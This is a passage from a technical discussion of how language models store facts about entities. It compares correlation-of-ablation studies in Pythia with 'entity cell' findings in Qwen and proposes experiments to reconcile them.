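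Ablating neuron i adds the vector wᵢ = (h̄ᵢ − hᵢ)vᵢ to the stream. Write g_A for the gradient of fact A's log probability, which points along its readout direction. Then

effectᵢ(A) ≈ wᵢ · g_A and effectᵢ(B) ≈ wᵢ · g_B.

Let C be the covariance matrix of the vectors wᵢ across the layer's neurons. It records how much these vectors vary in each direction and which directions vary together. The covariance of the two effects is g_A · C g_B and the variance of the first is g_A · C g_A, so

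r = (g_A · C g_B) / √[(g_A · C g_A)(g_B · C g_B)].

The correlation therefore depends on the two readout directions and on C. If the vectors vary equally in every direction, C is a multiple of the identity matrix, the multiple cancels, and r is the cosine of the angle between g_A and g_B. It then describes how the rest of the model reads the stream and doesn't measure how the neurons divide up the facts. Two random directions in Pythia's 2,560-dimensional stream typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so unrelated facts would have a correlation near zero.

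Sharing affects r through C. Suppose the two readout directions are at right angles, with gradients of equal length. Each ablation moves the stream by the same amount sᵢ along both, plus an unrelated amount along each one separately. If Var(n) is the variance of those unrelated amounts,

r = Var(s) / [Var(s) + Var(n)].

When the two variances are equal, r is 0.5 even though the cosine is 0. Single-step detokenization predicts a large Var(s), and so a high correlation, because each neuron that recognises Jordan adds all his facts at once. A low correlation is therefore evidence against single-step detokenization.

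This suggests comparing r with the cosine between g_A and g_B, which takes only one backward pass per fact to calculate. If r is well above the cosine, the neurons combine the two facts more than their readout directions alone would explain. The researcher can also keep both gradients and recalculate C with Tim Duncan's activations in place of Jordan's. If r barely changes, the overlap has little to do with Jordan.

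The assumptions hold only roughly. Trained output vectors are unlikely to vary equally in every direction, so it is better to calculate C than to assume its shape. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) gives some support for the first-order approximation. It found that for a variety of relations, a linear map plus a constant approximates how the model gets from its representation of the subject to the answer. The map can be calculated from the model's derivatives on a single prompt. But this finding is about how the model uses the subject's representation, and the MLP layers that build that representation may respond less linearly.

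Pooling several layers complicates the formula, because each layer has its own gradients and its own C. The layers with the largest effects then dominate r. Two facts may also depend on different layers. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) found that broad relations such as a place's continent sometimes needed fewer layers than specific ones such as a company's headquarters. Calculating r for each layer, as well as for all layers together, is therefore worthwhile.

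### Eight neurons, two ways to get zero

A signed correlation of zero can come from two opposite arrangements. The table gives invented effects of eight neurons on fact A and on two versions of fact B.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact A | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fact B, same neurons | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fact B, different neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

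Every row averages zero, so the numerator of r is the sum of the products. When B uses the same neurons as A, the first four products are 4, −4, −4 and 4, which add to 0. When B uses different neurons, every product is 0. The signed correlation is 0 in both cases.

Magnitude correlation shows whether the same neurons or different neurons affect the two facts. When the neurons are the same, their absolute effects on each fact are 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so the magnitude correlation is 1. When they are different, each neuron has an absolute effect of 2 on one fact and 0 on the other, so the magnitude correlation is −1.

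Real neurons can have such mixed effects, as Google DeepMind's baseball neuron does when it favours "baseball" over "football".

Separate neurons give a correlation of −1 here because each fact uses half of all the neurons, but they would not in a real network. If two facts each depended equally on their own 100 of 51,200 neurons, with none shared, the magnitude correlation would be about −0.002. General disturbance would then push it above zero, so the researcher should compare it with the floor from non-factual continuations. Only a result clearly above that floor is evidence of shared neurons.

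### What a low signed correlation rules out

A low signed correlation counts against neurons that support every fact about an entity about equally. How strongly it counts depends on the ceiling. Suppose each fact's true profile has one part that is the same for both facts and another part that is unrelated between them. If both profiles are equally reliable, the first part accounts for a share of the true variation equal to

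r / ceiling.

An r of 0.05 is 10% of a ceiling of 0.50, but 83% of a ceiling of 0.06. In the second case, the low correlation is only weak evidence that the facts are stored in different neurons. Google DeepMind reported no ceiling for Jordan's facts, so we cannot calculate this percentage for them.

Even with a good ceiling, the estimate is too low if the remaining parts tend to oppose each other, because they then cancel some of the agreement. It also measures a share of variation across all the neurons, so it can miss a single influential neuron, as the earlier calculation with one shared neuron showed.

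Three explanations remain open after a low signed correlation:

- The facts share neurons, but those neurons' outputs affect each fact differently.
- The facts use separate neurons.
- The individual effects are too small to measure.

The last explanation is a serious possibility if the model has several ways to retrieve a fact. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* distinguishes a primary path through the layers from alternative ones. If an alternative path can supply "basketball", disabling one neuron on the primary path may have almost no effect. A low ceiling would be a warning of this, because the effects measured with two wordings of the same fact would also correlate poorly.

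The same study used Patchscopes, a method that inserts a hidden vector into another prompt to see what the model can express from it. The model often retrieved an attribute even when Patchscopes detected no identity. If a model never forms a distinct representation of "this is Michael Jordan", there is little reason to expect it to retrieve all his facts together. But Patchscopes may have missed the identity.

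### Two answers of the same type

Jordan's draft year (1984) and Olympic year (1992) were the only pair with a moderate correlation. Later studies of how models represent numbers may explain this.

In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) took Llama 2 13B's hidden state at the last token of an entity's name and used regression to find the few directions in it most closely related to the number the model answers with. For birth years, seven directions explained 91% of the variation between people. The model normally gives the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year as 1902, but moving the hidden state along one of these directions shifted the answer to as early as 1880 and as late as 2012.

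Language models seem to represent different years in one person's life along overlapping directions. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models*, used the same regression method on the years in which 402 people were born, died and began work. Some overlap is inevitable because people born later also start work later, so the team used partial correlations to allow for it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the predictions of a regression trained on the start of work still had a partial correlation above 0.4 with birth year, but below 0.2 with the start of work itself. Takagi and colleagues conclude that the model does not clearly separate the two years.

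The measurements come mostly from the end of the question, where the model has already processed which year it needs to supply. A version with only the entity's name gave slightly weaker correlations between attributes, averaged over people and places. This suggests some overlap at the name too, although a regression across hundreds of people cannot show whether individual neurons support two different years for the same person.

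If 1984 and 1992 have overlapping readout directions, neurons' effects on them can correlate even if no neuron represents Jordan as a whole. Neurons that raise the scores of years in general could cause this, but their effect on log probability may be small. Suppose years already have a combined probability of 0.80. A neuron that raises every year's score by 0.1 then raises the log probability of "1984" by only about 0.02, because the other years' scores rise by the same amount.

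A neuron could instead carry information about when Jordan played. Removing it would shift probability towards earlier or later years in both answers, and the effect on each answer would depend on which other years are likely. If the likely alternatives to 1984 are mostly later and those to 1992 are mostly earlier, a shift towards later years harms the 1984 answer and helps the 1992 one, which contributes to a negative signed correlation. Jordan also played at the 1984 Olympics, so a neuron that specifically promotes "1984" would help the draft answer and harm the Olympic one.

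Google DeepMind did not give the sign of the correlation. A researcher could separate these explanations by recording the probability of every plausible year after each ablation. If all years become less likely, the neuron promotes years in general. If both sets of answers move earlier or both move later, the neuron supplies a time period. This would be a limited kind of sharing, in which the model uses one piece of information about Jordan for two facts.

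### Related facts and repeated properties

A moderate correlation can also arise when one fact implies another. Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, tested pairs of prompts such as "X lives in the city of" and "X lives in the country of". They replaced X with about 10,000 words, used half of the words to fit a linear map from the scores of city names to the scores of country names, and tested the map on the other half.

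In Llama 3 models, the map predicted the second set of scores well for related attributes, such as city, country and continent, but much worse for unrelated ones, such as city and gender. When the relationship was strong, the same map could also estimate how training on a city would change the scores for countries. This suggests that the readout directions of such facts overlap, although the team measured changes to the model's weights rather than to the stream at a name.

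The overlap didn't always match real-world relationships. The map gave Indianapolis a much higher weight for India than for the USA and was poor at predicting a company from its chief executive. Peng and colleagues attribute the linear relationship largely to how the model represents its vocabulary. A moderate correlation between "Chicago" and "NBA" could therefore come from an association between the words, even if the model never derives Jordan's league from his team. A weak correlation between two facts that imply each other wouldn't be surprising either.

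Prompts that ask for the same property are an extreme case. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025), Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues fitted a linear decoder for each relation and tested it on the subjects of every other relation. Three of the relations involved the gender associated with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. Their decoders were interchangeable, with about 65% accuracy whichever one the team used. Decoders for relations without a common property usually failed on each other's subjects.

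Christ and colleagues conclude that the decoders extract broad properties, such as country or gender, rather than particular relations. If that holds for facts about one person, "Jordan is from the country of" and "Jordan played for the national team of" would share an answer and have nearly the same readout direction. A correlation near the ceiling would then be unsurprising. But the experiment compared relations with different subjects, so it didn't directly test two facts about the same entity.

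### Attention heads that read several facts

Attention heads can also link facts, because the model uses them to move information from the name to the end of the prompt. *Summing Up the Facts* studied this in Pythia 2.8B, the model used in the Jordan experiment, with 106 prompts covering ten relations. It describes recall as additive, meaning that several components each raise the score of the correct answer and together can produce it even if none could alone.

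The paper illustrates this with a toy test for whether a number is divisible by 6. One component adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5, so the total is positive only when both conditions hold. In factual recall, one group of contributions adds to the totals of the subject's attributes, and another adds to the totals of answers that fit the relation. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball gets the highest total because it is both an attribute of Jordan and a sport.

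Four kinds of component make these contributions at the end of the prompt. Subject heads read mainly from the name, relation heads read mainly from the relation words, and mixed heads read from both. MLP layers raise the scores of many answers that fit the relation without favouring the correct one. The paper classes a head as a subject head if, through that head, the name contributes more than ten times as much to the correct answer's score as the relation words do. A neuron at " Jordan" can influence the answer mainly through subject heads and mixed heads.

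Some subject heads extract the same attribute whatever the prompt is about, but this alone does not create a correlation. For example, head 17 in layer 22 extracts basketball and no other sport. Suppose a neuron feeds this head, and the prompt is about Jordan's country. The head still raises the score of "basketball", but if that word has a probability of 0.001, raising its score by 0.1 lowers the log probability of the correct country by only about 0.0001. The neuron therefore has almost no effect on the country prediction, although it matters for the sport prediction.

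A head that extracts several attributes at once is more likely to create a correlation, because a neuron that feeds it could affect more than one answer. Head 2 in layer 17, for example, extracts many related facts about countries, including currencies and cities. *Summing Up the Facts* also often found heads extracting "basketball" and "NBA" together.

Yet the correlation between basketball and NBA was below moderate in the Jordan experiment. The heads that extract both attributes may contribute little to each answer, or they may read the two attributes from separate directions produced by different neurons.

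*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) still describes recall as additive, but gives the relation a larger role in what heads read from the name. It tested four open-weight models on questions whose answer depends on a stated year. The relation changed how much each attention head read from the last subject token, and ablating what the relation-sensitive heads read from that token damaged correct answers. If different questions rely on different heads, two facts can have dissimilar readout directions even when the same neurons supply both.

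*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* tested how well a linear classifier could identify which of five relations was involved from the attention heads' outputs. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. In four Llama and Qwen models, the classifier reached about 90% using each head's full output just before the answer, and about 65% using only what the heads took from the subject's last token. The heads therefore seem to take partly different information from the subject for different relations. But the subjects also differed between relations, so some of the 65% may reflect the subject rather than the relation.

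### High correlations

If a model uses the same neurons to recall all its facts about an entity, we would expect a correlation close to the ceiling. Yona and colleagues give an example of one such neuron, for Barack Obama in Qwen2.5-7B. When they multiplied its activation by −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, on a scale where 1 is normal, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

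The Trump comparison makes general damage an unlikely explanation. But reversing and tripling an activation is much more drastic than replacing it with an average, so mean ablation of the same neuron could have a far smaller effect. With only one such neuron among tens of thousands, the correlation might stay low even though the facts share that neuron.

General damage to the model's processing of the name can also produce a high correlation. The non-factual control "Michael Jordan walked into the" may miss some of this damage, because a model may be able to predict "room" without reading the name closely. A better additional control is a prompt that makes the model repeat the name, such as "Michael Jordan sat down. Then Michael", scored on "Jordan". This requires the model to use the name but not to recall anything about him. If ablating a neuron harms both this prediction and the factual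 ones, the neuron probably affects how the model processes the name in general.

Neurons can also control whether the model retrieves facts at all. Google DeepMind found that MLP layer 1 seems to help later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete, and so whether to extract a sport, but doesn't help determine which sport. Disabling such neurons could weaken several facts together without removing any of them from the residual stream. The Jordan experiment started at layer 2, so it didn't test the neurons in layer 1.

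A high correlation is compatible with either single-step detokenization or hash and lookup. Under hash and lookup, a neuron may add only a code for Jordan's identity, but its measured effects also include the facts that later neurons look up with that code.

Calculating the correlation separately for each layer can help to distinguish single-step detokenization from hash and lookup. Under single-step detokenization, the correlation should be high in any layer where neurons recognise Jordan. Under hash and lookup, there should be more sharing in the early layers that build the code than in the later layers that look up separate facts. The early sharing may show up only in the magnitude correlation, because damaging the code can help one lookup and harm another.

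### Reading the two correlations together

The magnitude correlation will often be lower than the signed one. For example, if the effects are jointly normal with a signed correlation of 0.50, the magnitude correlation is about 0.22. Each correlation therefore needs its own ceiling and floor. In the table, "floor" again means the value from non-factual continuations.

| Signed correlation | Magnitude correlation | Compatible readings | Next test |
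|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Near the floor | Separate neurons, or effects too small to measure | Check the ceiling. If it is also low, improve the measurements or ablate groups of neurons. |
| Near zero | Clearly above the floor | Shared neurons that affect the two facts differently | Check whether the top neurons overlap and whether their effects have mixed signs. |
| Moderate | At or above the floor | Same answer type, related facts, or heads that read both attributes | Compare r with the cosine between the gradients. Pair each fact with one of a different type. |
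| Near the ceiling | Near the ceiling | Neurons for the whole entity, general damage, a repeated property, or one extreme neuron | Test another entity and the repeated-name prompt. Recalculate r without the strongest neurons. |
| Clearly negative | Above the floor | Neurons that help one answer and harm the other | Record the scores of both answers and their main rivals after each prompt. |

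## What other studies found about neurons shared between facts

Most other studies of this question identify the neurons that matter most for each fact and count how many the facts share, rather than correlating effects between facts. They usually find little overlap between different kinds of fact, which agrees with the result for Jordan. Yona and colleagues start from the entity instead, and report single neurons whose suppression damages recall of one entity but not of others.

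### Knowledge neurons

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* studied BERT, an older language model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text. The version used has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. The team worded each fact in about nine ways, scored how much each neuron contributed to the answer for each wording, and kept the neurons that scored high on most of them. For comparison, the team also chose neurons by activation alone.

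| How the team chose the neurons | Neurons per fact | Shared by two facts with the same relation | Shared by two facts with different relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the answer | 4.13 | 1.23 | 0.09 |
| Activation alone | 3.96 | 2.85 | 1.92 |

The team tuned its selection rule until each fact had between two and five neurons on average, so the average of 4.13 reflects that choice as much as anything about BERT. The overlaps are more informative. Facts with different relations share only about 2% of their neurons, although two random sets of four neurons would share far fewer, about 0.0005 neurons on average.

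A test of sharing has to measure neurons' effects, because the same neurons can be active for two facts without contributing much to either. Judging by activation alone, the team would have concluded that nearly half the neurons serve both facts. But setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by only 1.5% on average, compared with 29% for the neurons chosen by contribution.

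These numbers don't show whether facts about one entity share neurons, because the team sorted pairs of facts only by relation. A pair with different relations might combine Ireland's capital with a Chinese footballer's birthplace, which have no entity in common. Pairs about the same entity would barely affect the average. Even if each of the 27,738 facts shared all its neurons with one other fact about the same entity, the average over all pairs with different relations would rise by only about 0.00015.

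The team also measured neurons at the blank, where the answer goes, rather than at the name. BERT processes text in both directions, so a neuron at the blank can respond to the entity and the relation together. In Pythia, the neurons at " Jordan" fire before the model has processed the words that specify which fact to recall. Facts about one entity could therefore use separate neurons at the blank and still share all their neurons at the name.

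Another measurement in the study suggests that its method would miss neurons for an entity. The team collected web texts that mention both the entity and the answer, then hid the answer. On these texts, a fact's knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485. On texts collected only because they mention the entity, the average was 0.019, almost the same as on random texts. The neurons respond when a text expresses the fact, not whenever it mentions the entity.

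The overlap between facts with the same relation is harder to interpret, because such facts often have the same answer. Kuwait and Japan are both in Asia, for example, so a neuron that promotes "Asia" would count for both. Still, there is some evidence that neurons serve a relation as a whole. The team took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among facts about places of birth and set their output vectors to zero. BERT's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the right words less well, rose by 107% on those facts but by only 1% on other relations.

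### Neurons for a relation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for relation-specific neurons in the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2. They chose 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive and a person's mother, and used prompts like "The CEO of NVIDIA is? Answer:". For each relation, they ranked neurons by how well their activity distinguished its prompts from prompts about other relations. They then set the top 3,000 neurons to zero and tested the model on 50 facts whose subjects they had not used to choose the neurons.

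Liu and colleagues define a neuron more broadly than usual. Llama's MLP is gated, so each hidden unit has two values, and they count both as neurons, along with every coordinate of the MLP's output. This gives 835,584 neurons in the 7B model, compared with about 352,000 hidden units, so their 3,000 neurons are roughly 0.4% of the total.

Zeroing these neurons lowered accuracy on most relations, while zeroing 3,000 random ones made little difference. The test subjects were new, so the neurons can't have mattered only for particular people or companies. They seem to support one kind of fact about many entities, which is the opposite of an entity cell.

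The overlap between relations varies widely. In the 7B model, the lists of neurons for a person's occupation and for an athlete's playing position have 297 neurons in common, compared with about 11 expected by chance. The lists for a person's father and mother have 2,053 in common, which is two-thirds of each list.

Father and mother are also the only two relations in the study with many subjects in common, mostly celebrities. They are therefore the study's closest test of whether several facts about one entity share neurons, and they have by far the largest overlap. The shared subjects could explain this overlap, but so could the similarity of the two relations, since the answers to both are names of parents. Liu and colleagues averaged each neuron's activity over every token in the prompt, so a neuron that responds to words about parents could rank highly for both relations whoever the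 prompt is about. Comparing two dissimilar relations about the same celebrities, such as mother and occupation, would help separate these explanations.

The study also found that zeroing the neurons for one relation sometimes improved accuracy on another. In the 7B model, accuracy on people's mothers improved in five of the 11 cases where another relation's neurons were zeroed. Such mixed effects would lower the signed correlation between facts.

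The model also showed a good deal of redundancy. Across the 12 relations, 103 answers stayed correct when the team zeroed the top 1,000 neurons but not when it zeroed the top 3,000. Zeroing only the additional 2,000 neurons made just 25 of those 103 answers wrong. The other 78 failed only when both groups were zeroed, so ablating either group alone would have made its neurons look unimportant for those answers.

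The facts that survived the loss of 3,000 neurons tended to be more common in Dolma, a large public collection of text that the team used as a stand-in for Llama's unpublished training data. The difference was statistically significant in the 13B model (p = 0.03) but not in the 7B model (p = 0.11). If the difference is real, it is a problem for the ablation test, which favours famous entities such as Jordan, because facts about them may be the least affected by the loss of a single neuron.

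### Backup sets of neurons

*Cracking Factual Knowledge* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), from the same group that tested how wording changes knowledge neurons, is mainly about redundancy. The researchers propose that a model can store one fact in several sets of neurons, each of which is enough to produce the answer, and that each set also helps to store other facts. They call such sets degenerate knowledge neurons. In biology, degeneracy means that different structures can do the same job. In their illustration, a set of four neurons and a set of two both store the dominant variant of COVID-19, but the first also stores China's capital and the second also stores that of the United States.

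Chen and colleagues found these sets in GPT-2 and LLaMA2-7b by locating the knowledge neurons for a fact, grouping those that were strongly connected to each other, and keeping the groups that could produce the answer when active. To test for redundancy, they suppressed the groups one after another. The probability of the answer fell by less than 20% as long as one group remained, then by about 40% to 60% once they had suppressed them all.

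This suggests that single-neuron ablation is an insensitive test. Here, ablating one or more whole groups of neurons lowered the probability by 20% or less, which is a fall of at most 0.22 in log probability. Ablating a single neuron from one group would usually have a smaller effect, so two facts could depend on exactly the same groups and still have effect profiles that are mostly noise.

Chen and colleagues' result is limited evidence for sharing. They selected groups that could each produce the answer, so the result shows that backups exist but not how common they are. Their description of degeneracy includes the more relevant claim that each group stores different other facts, but their formal criteria refer only to the fact in question, so they did not measure this. They also acknowledge that several other papers have challenged the theory of knowledge neurons, which their method depends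 on.

### How Yona and colleagues found entity cells

All three studies start with a fact or a relation. Yona and colleagues kept the entity fixed and varied the relation before its name, as in "The reputation of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron's activation on the last token of the name.

They then looked for the neuron that responds most strongly and most consistently. For each prompt, they standardised the neuron's activation:

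z = (activation − average on generic prompts) / standard deviation on generic prompts.

The generic prompts were 399 unrelated sentence fragments, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". The stability score for the neuron is

score = (average of z)² / standard deviation of z,

where both values come from the prompts about the entity. (Both formulas also include a tiny constant to avoid division by zero.) For example, a neuron with z values of 8 and 10 has an average of 9 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 81. A neuron with values of 4 and 14 has the same average but a standard deviation of 5, so it scores only 16. The top-scoring neuron in the whole model becomes the candidate entity cell.

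The score compares the entity with generic text, not with other entities, so a neuron that fired equally for every politician could score highly for Trump. This doesn't seem to have happened much. The list for Qwen2.5-7B has 197 different neurons for 200 entities, so the method is not just finding a few neurons that respond to any famous name.

The score may favour neurons in early layers. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99% of the candidates were in layers 0 to 5. Yona and colleagues stress that the architecture doesn't force this, since their search covered every layer. But a word like "reputation" comes before the name, and in the early layers attention has had fewer chances to carry information from that word to the name. Activations at the name should therefore vary less between prompts in those layers, which raises the score. The candidates in the other model families were spread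 more broadly and lay deeper, so any such bias doesn't guarantee that the score picks early neurons.

The other problem is the small number of prompts. The team lists 100 templates but gives two as the number of prompts per entity, and names this as a limitation. With two prompts, a neuron can look very stable by chance. If its z values were 3.000 and 3.001, its score would be about 18,000, far above that of the neuron with values of 8 and 10. Qwen2.5-7B has more than 500,000 neurons, so a few such coincidences are likely, and some of the candidates that failed the later tests may have been among them.

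### Suppressing and activating a cell

Yona and colleagues tested whether a candidate neuron matters by multiplying its activation by a factor α, which they lowered in steps from 1 to −3. A factor of 0 is zero ablation, and a negative factor makes the neuron subtract its output vector instead of adding it. They applied the factor at every token position, although most of the effect comes from positions where the neuron normally fires.

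Barack Obama's cell is neuron 10941 in layer 2. Intervening on it at α = −3 cut recall of Obama to 0.123 but left recall of Trump at 0.996. The recall score is based on log probabilities and uses unfamiliar names as its baseline, so 0.123 suggests that the model could recall little more about Obama than about someone with an unfamiliar name. It could still continue the text fluently.

The team tested 200 cells by ablation and called the 131 that passed trustworthy. Cells for people passed somewhat less often than cells for other entities. They passed for 26 of the 48 people (54%), compared with 56 of the 82 places (68%).

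The team also tested whether activating a cell could supply the facts when the name was missing. It took questions like "Who is the spouse of Barack Obama?" and replaced the name with "X". It then gave the model the average internal state for an entity at "X", and moved just one neuron away from that average:

new activation = m + α(v − m),

where m is the neuron's average over entities and v is its value for Obama.

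The test covered the 109 questions for which the model had a correct answer among its top five tokens when the name was present. Activating the entity's own cell recovered 63.3% of these answers, compared with 1.8% for either another entity's cell or the average state alone. Using five neurons instead of one increased the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 of 79.

This is striking evidence that one neuron's output can steer the model towards a particular entity. It is weaker evidence about normal recall, because the team chose the best of nine strengths (α) for each entity, and the largest, 200, moves the neuron 200 times as far from its average as the real name would. Choosing the best strength also makes the result look better than a single fixed strength would, but it can't explain all of it. If a useless neuron succeeded 1.8% of the time at each strength, nine independent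 attempts would raise this to about 15%, well short of 63%.

The experiment also provides limited evidence about neurons storing several facts, because it included at most two questions per entity. If the 79 entities are those with at least one known answer, as seems likely from the numbers, the model knew both answers for only 30 of them. For the other 49, the test covers a single fact and can't show sharing. A correct answer in the top five may also sometimes reflect a loose association. Activating a neuron for Paris could make "France" likely after many questions, whether or not the model is answering the question it was given. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that first-token scores can pick up such priming, and that they tested few relations.

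### Names that share a cell

The three pairs of entities that share a neuron in Qwen2.5-7B are Japan and the Empire of Japan, Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the team recorded activations on the last token of each name, so these neurons might respond to a word like "Madrid" more than to the city or the football club.

This can't explain every cell. Mexico and New Mexico also end in the same word, but their cells are in different layers. The team found the same cell for most misspellings of Obama's name, for "FBI" and its full form, and for Paris written in several scripts. These results suggest that the cells respond to something more abstract than one string of letters.

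The Troy neuron passed the ablation test as a cell for Troy but failed it as a cell for Helen of Troy. So a neuron can have the most stable response to a name without being the one that recall depends on.

### Results in other models

Yona and colleagues ran the same tests on six other models. The table gives the results for all but Qwen3-8B, for which they used a different filter. The last column shows the results of activating the five top-ranked neurons for each entity.

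| Model | Cells that passed the ablation test, out of 200 | Of those, entities that passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 123 | not stated |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model is almost as strong as the base model and has the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities. But it is the base model with further training, so this shows that the cells remain after that training, not that a second model developed them independently. Qwen3-8B is a better test, and its effects were weaker. Only 42 entities had both a reliable cell and a question the model could answer, and the Obama and Trump comparison was noisy, so the team also reported one between London and Paris.

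Outside the Qwen family, at most about a fifth of the cells passed the ablation test. OLMo had the best activation results, but suppressing its Obama cell also damaged recall of facts about Trump. Yona and colleagues suggest that the difference between models may come from training data, and they call for like-for-like replications in other models. So far, strong entity cells seem limited to one model and its close relative, with weaker versions in others.

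### Comparing the results from 2023 and 2026

The two experiments differ in almost every respect, so their results do not directly contradict each other. One found that neurons matter for separate facts about Jordan, and the other found a neuron that matters for facts about Obama in general.

| | Google DeepMind, 2023 | Yona and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
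| Entities | Michael Jordan | 200, none of them Michael Jordan |
| Facts per entity | Nine | Two questions in the main tests |
| Neurons tested | All those in layers 2 to 6 | The top-ranked one in the whole model |
| Change to the neuron | Replaced by its average over 1,500 athletes | Multiplied by a factor as low as −3 |
| Position of the change | The " Jordan" token | Every token |
| Measure | Correlation between facts across neurons | Recall of the entity compared with a control |

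The difference in models could account for the whole disagreement. Entity cells are much weaker in four other model families, and neither team tested the other's model. Pythia might have no strong entity cells. Choe and colleagues found that Qwen models recall facts somewhat differently, with more help from early attention, which makes this explanation more plausible.

Google DeepMind's 2023 experiment did not ablate individual neurons in layers 0 and 1, so it could have missed a cell for Jordan there. In Qwen2.5-7B, 41 of the 131 trustworthy cells are in layer 1.

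The missing layers probably explain only part of the difference, since 90 of the 131 trustworthy cells are in layers 2 to 5 and none are in layer 0. A Jordan cell is also unlikely in the layers that Google DeepMind skipped. Pythia's attention and MLP run side by side within each layer, so the MLP in layer 0 receives only the token " Jordan" and can't distinguish Michael Jordan from any other Jordan. The MLP in layer 1 receives the first name too, but Google DeepMind found that it was not important for looking up an athlete's sport. It could still matter for other facts, which the team did not check.

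Moving α from 1 to −3 changes the neuron by four times its normal activation. If a neuron responds to only one athlete, its average over 1,500 athletes is close to its resting value, so mean ablation resembles setting α to 0 and changes the neuron only a quarter as much. If recall of Obama fell in proportion to the change, zero ablation would lower it to about 0.78 instead of 0.123. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the response may not be linear. Besides removing information, reversing the neuron pushes the residual stream in a direction that the model may rarely encounter.

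Yona and colleagues picked one neuron for each entity because it stood out. This is the right way to find an unusual neuron, but it doesn't show how facts are distributed across the other half a million. The correlation has the opposite weakness and can miss the one neuron that matters most.

### Can both results be true?

Suppose an early neuron responds to the full name and adds a vector that means roughly "this is Michael Jordan". Separate later neurons read that vector and add the sport, the team and the draft year. Suppressing the early neuron would damage every fact, while suppressing a later one would damage only the fact it adds. This would be a simple form of hash and lookup, in which a single neuron produces most of the code for a famous name.

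The earlier calculation for one shared neuron applies here too. If e is the early neuron's effect on each of two facts, and the other neurons' effects are unrelated between the facts, with squares that add up to V for each fact,

r ≈ e² / (e² + V).

In an invented example, each fact has its own 100 lookup neurons with effects of −0.05, and the remaining neurons have random effects with a standard deviation of 0.002. With 51,200 neurons, V is about 0.45.

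| Effect of the early neuron on both facts | What remains of each answer's probability | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 90% | 0.02 |
| −0.3 | 74% | 0.17 |
| −1.0 | 37% | 0.69 |
| −2.0 | 14% | 0.90 |

The two results are compatible if mean ablation of the early neuron has a modest effect, perhaps because other neurons also help to identify the name, but they are hard to reconcile if the effect is large. If ablating a neuron cut every answer's probability by two-thirds, that neuron would have raised all 36 of Jordan's correlations and appeared as an outlier in every scatter plot. Google DeepMind's very low correlations are therefore decent evidence against a dominant Jordan cell in layers 2 to 6 of Pythia, but not against a weaker one.

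Yona and colleagues' interpretation is close to this combined account. They describe the neurons as access points to distributed factual circuits, and don't claim that each neuron contains all the facts. But their activation experiment can't confirm this interpretation. The later layers ran as usual after the team activated a neuron, so the answer could have come from that neuron's output vector or from other neurons that responded to it.

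An experiment on Obama's cell in Qwen2.5-7B could separate these possibilities:

1. Choose eight or more unrelated facts about Obama that the model knows, and put the name before the relation in every prompt.
2. Replace the cell's activation with its average over other well-known people, and record the effect on each fact. Run the model in 32-bit precision, not the 16-bit precision that Yona and colleagues used.
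3. Repeat the ablation while holding the outputs of all later MLP layers at the last name token at their original values.
4. Ablate the other neurons in the early layers one at a time, then calculate the correlations between facts with and without the cell.

If the neuron gives access to facts that later neurons supply, ablating it should harm recall of most of the facts in step 2, and much of that harm should disappear in step 3. The correlations in step 4 should be low without the neuron. If the harm in step 3 is as large as before, later attention heads are probably reading the facts from what the neuron itself adds, as single-step detokenization predicts.

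A third possible outcome is that mean ablation has almost no effect in step 2. The cell would then be useful for steering the model towards or away from Obama, but the model would not depend on it for ordinary recall. The same procedure would work on Jordan in Pythia, where one could use the stability score to find a candidate cell and then test that cell on the nine original facts.

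## Testing groups of neurons, directions and edits

When ablating a single neuron has too small an effect to measure, researchers can ablate many neurons together. They can also change a direction in the residual stream that no single neuron controls, or edit the model's weights and see what else changes.

### Ablating a group

Suppose 100 of the 51,200 neurons in layers 2 to 6 of Pythia support both Jordan's sport and his draft year, and ablating any one of them lowers each log probability by 0.02. If every measurement also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the signed correlation is only about 0.008, which is within the range that shuffling produces. But if the effects add up, ablating all 100 together lowers each log probability by 2, cutting each probability by 86%.

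The researcher still has to find those 100 neurons. Averaging each effect over nine wordings reduces the noise to a third. The 100 neurons then stand out by six standard deviations, but the correlation rises only to about 0.07.

The test has five steps:

1. Measure every neuron's effect on fact A with several wordings, and choose the k neurons whose ablation lowers the answer's log probability most on average.
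2. Replace all k activations on the last name token with their averages in a single run.
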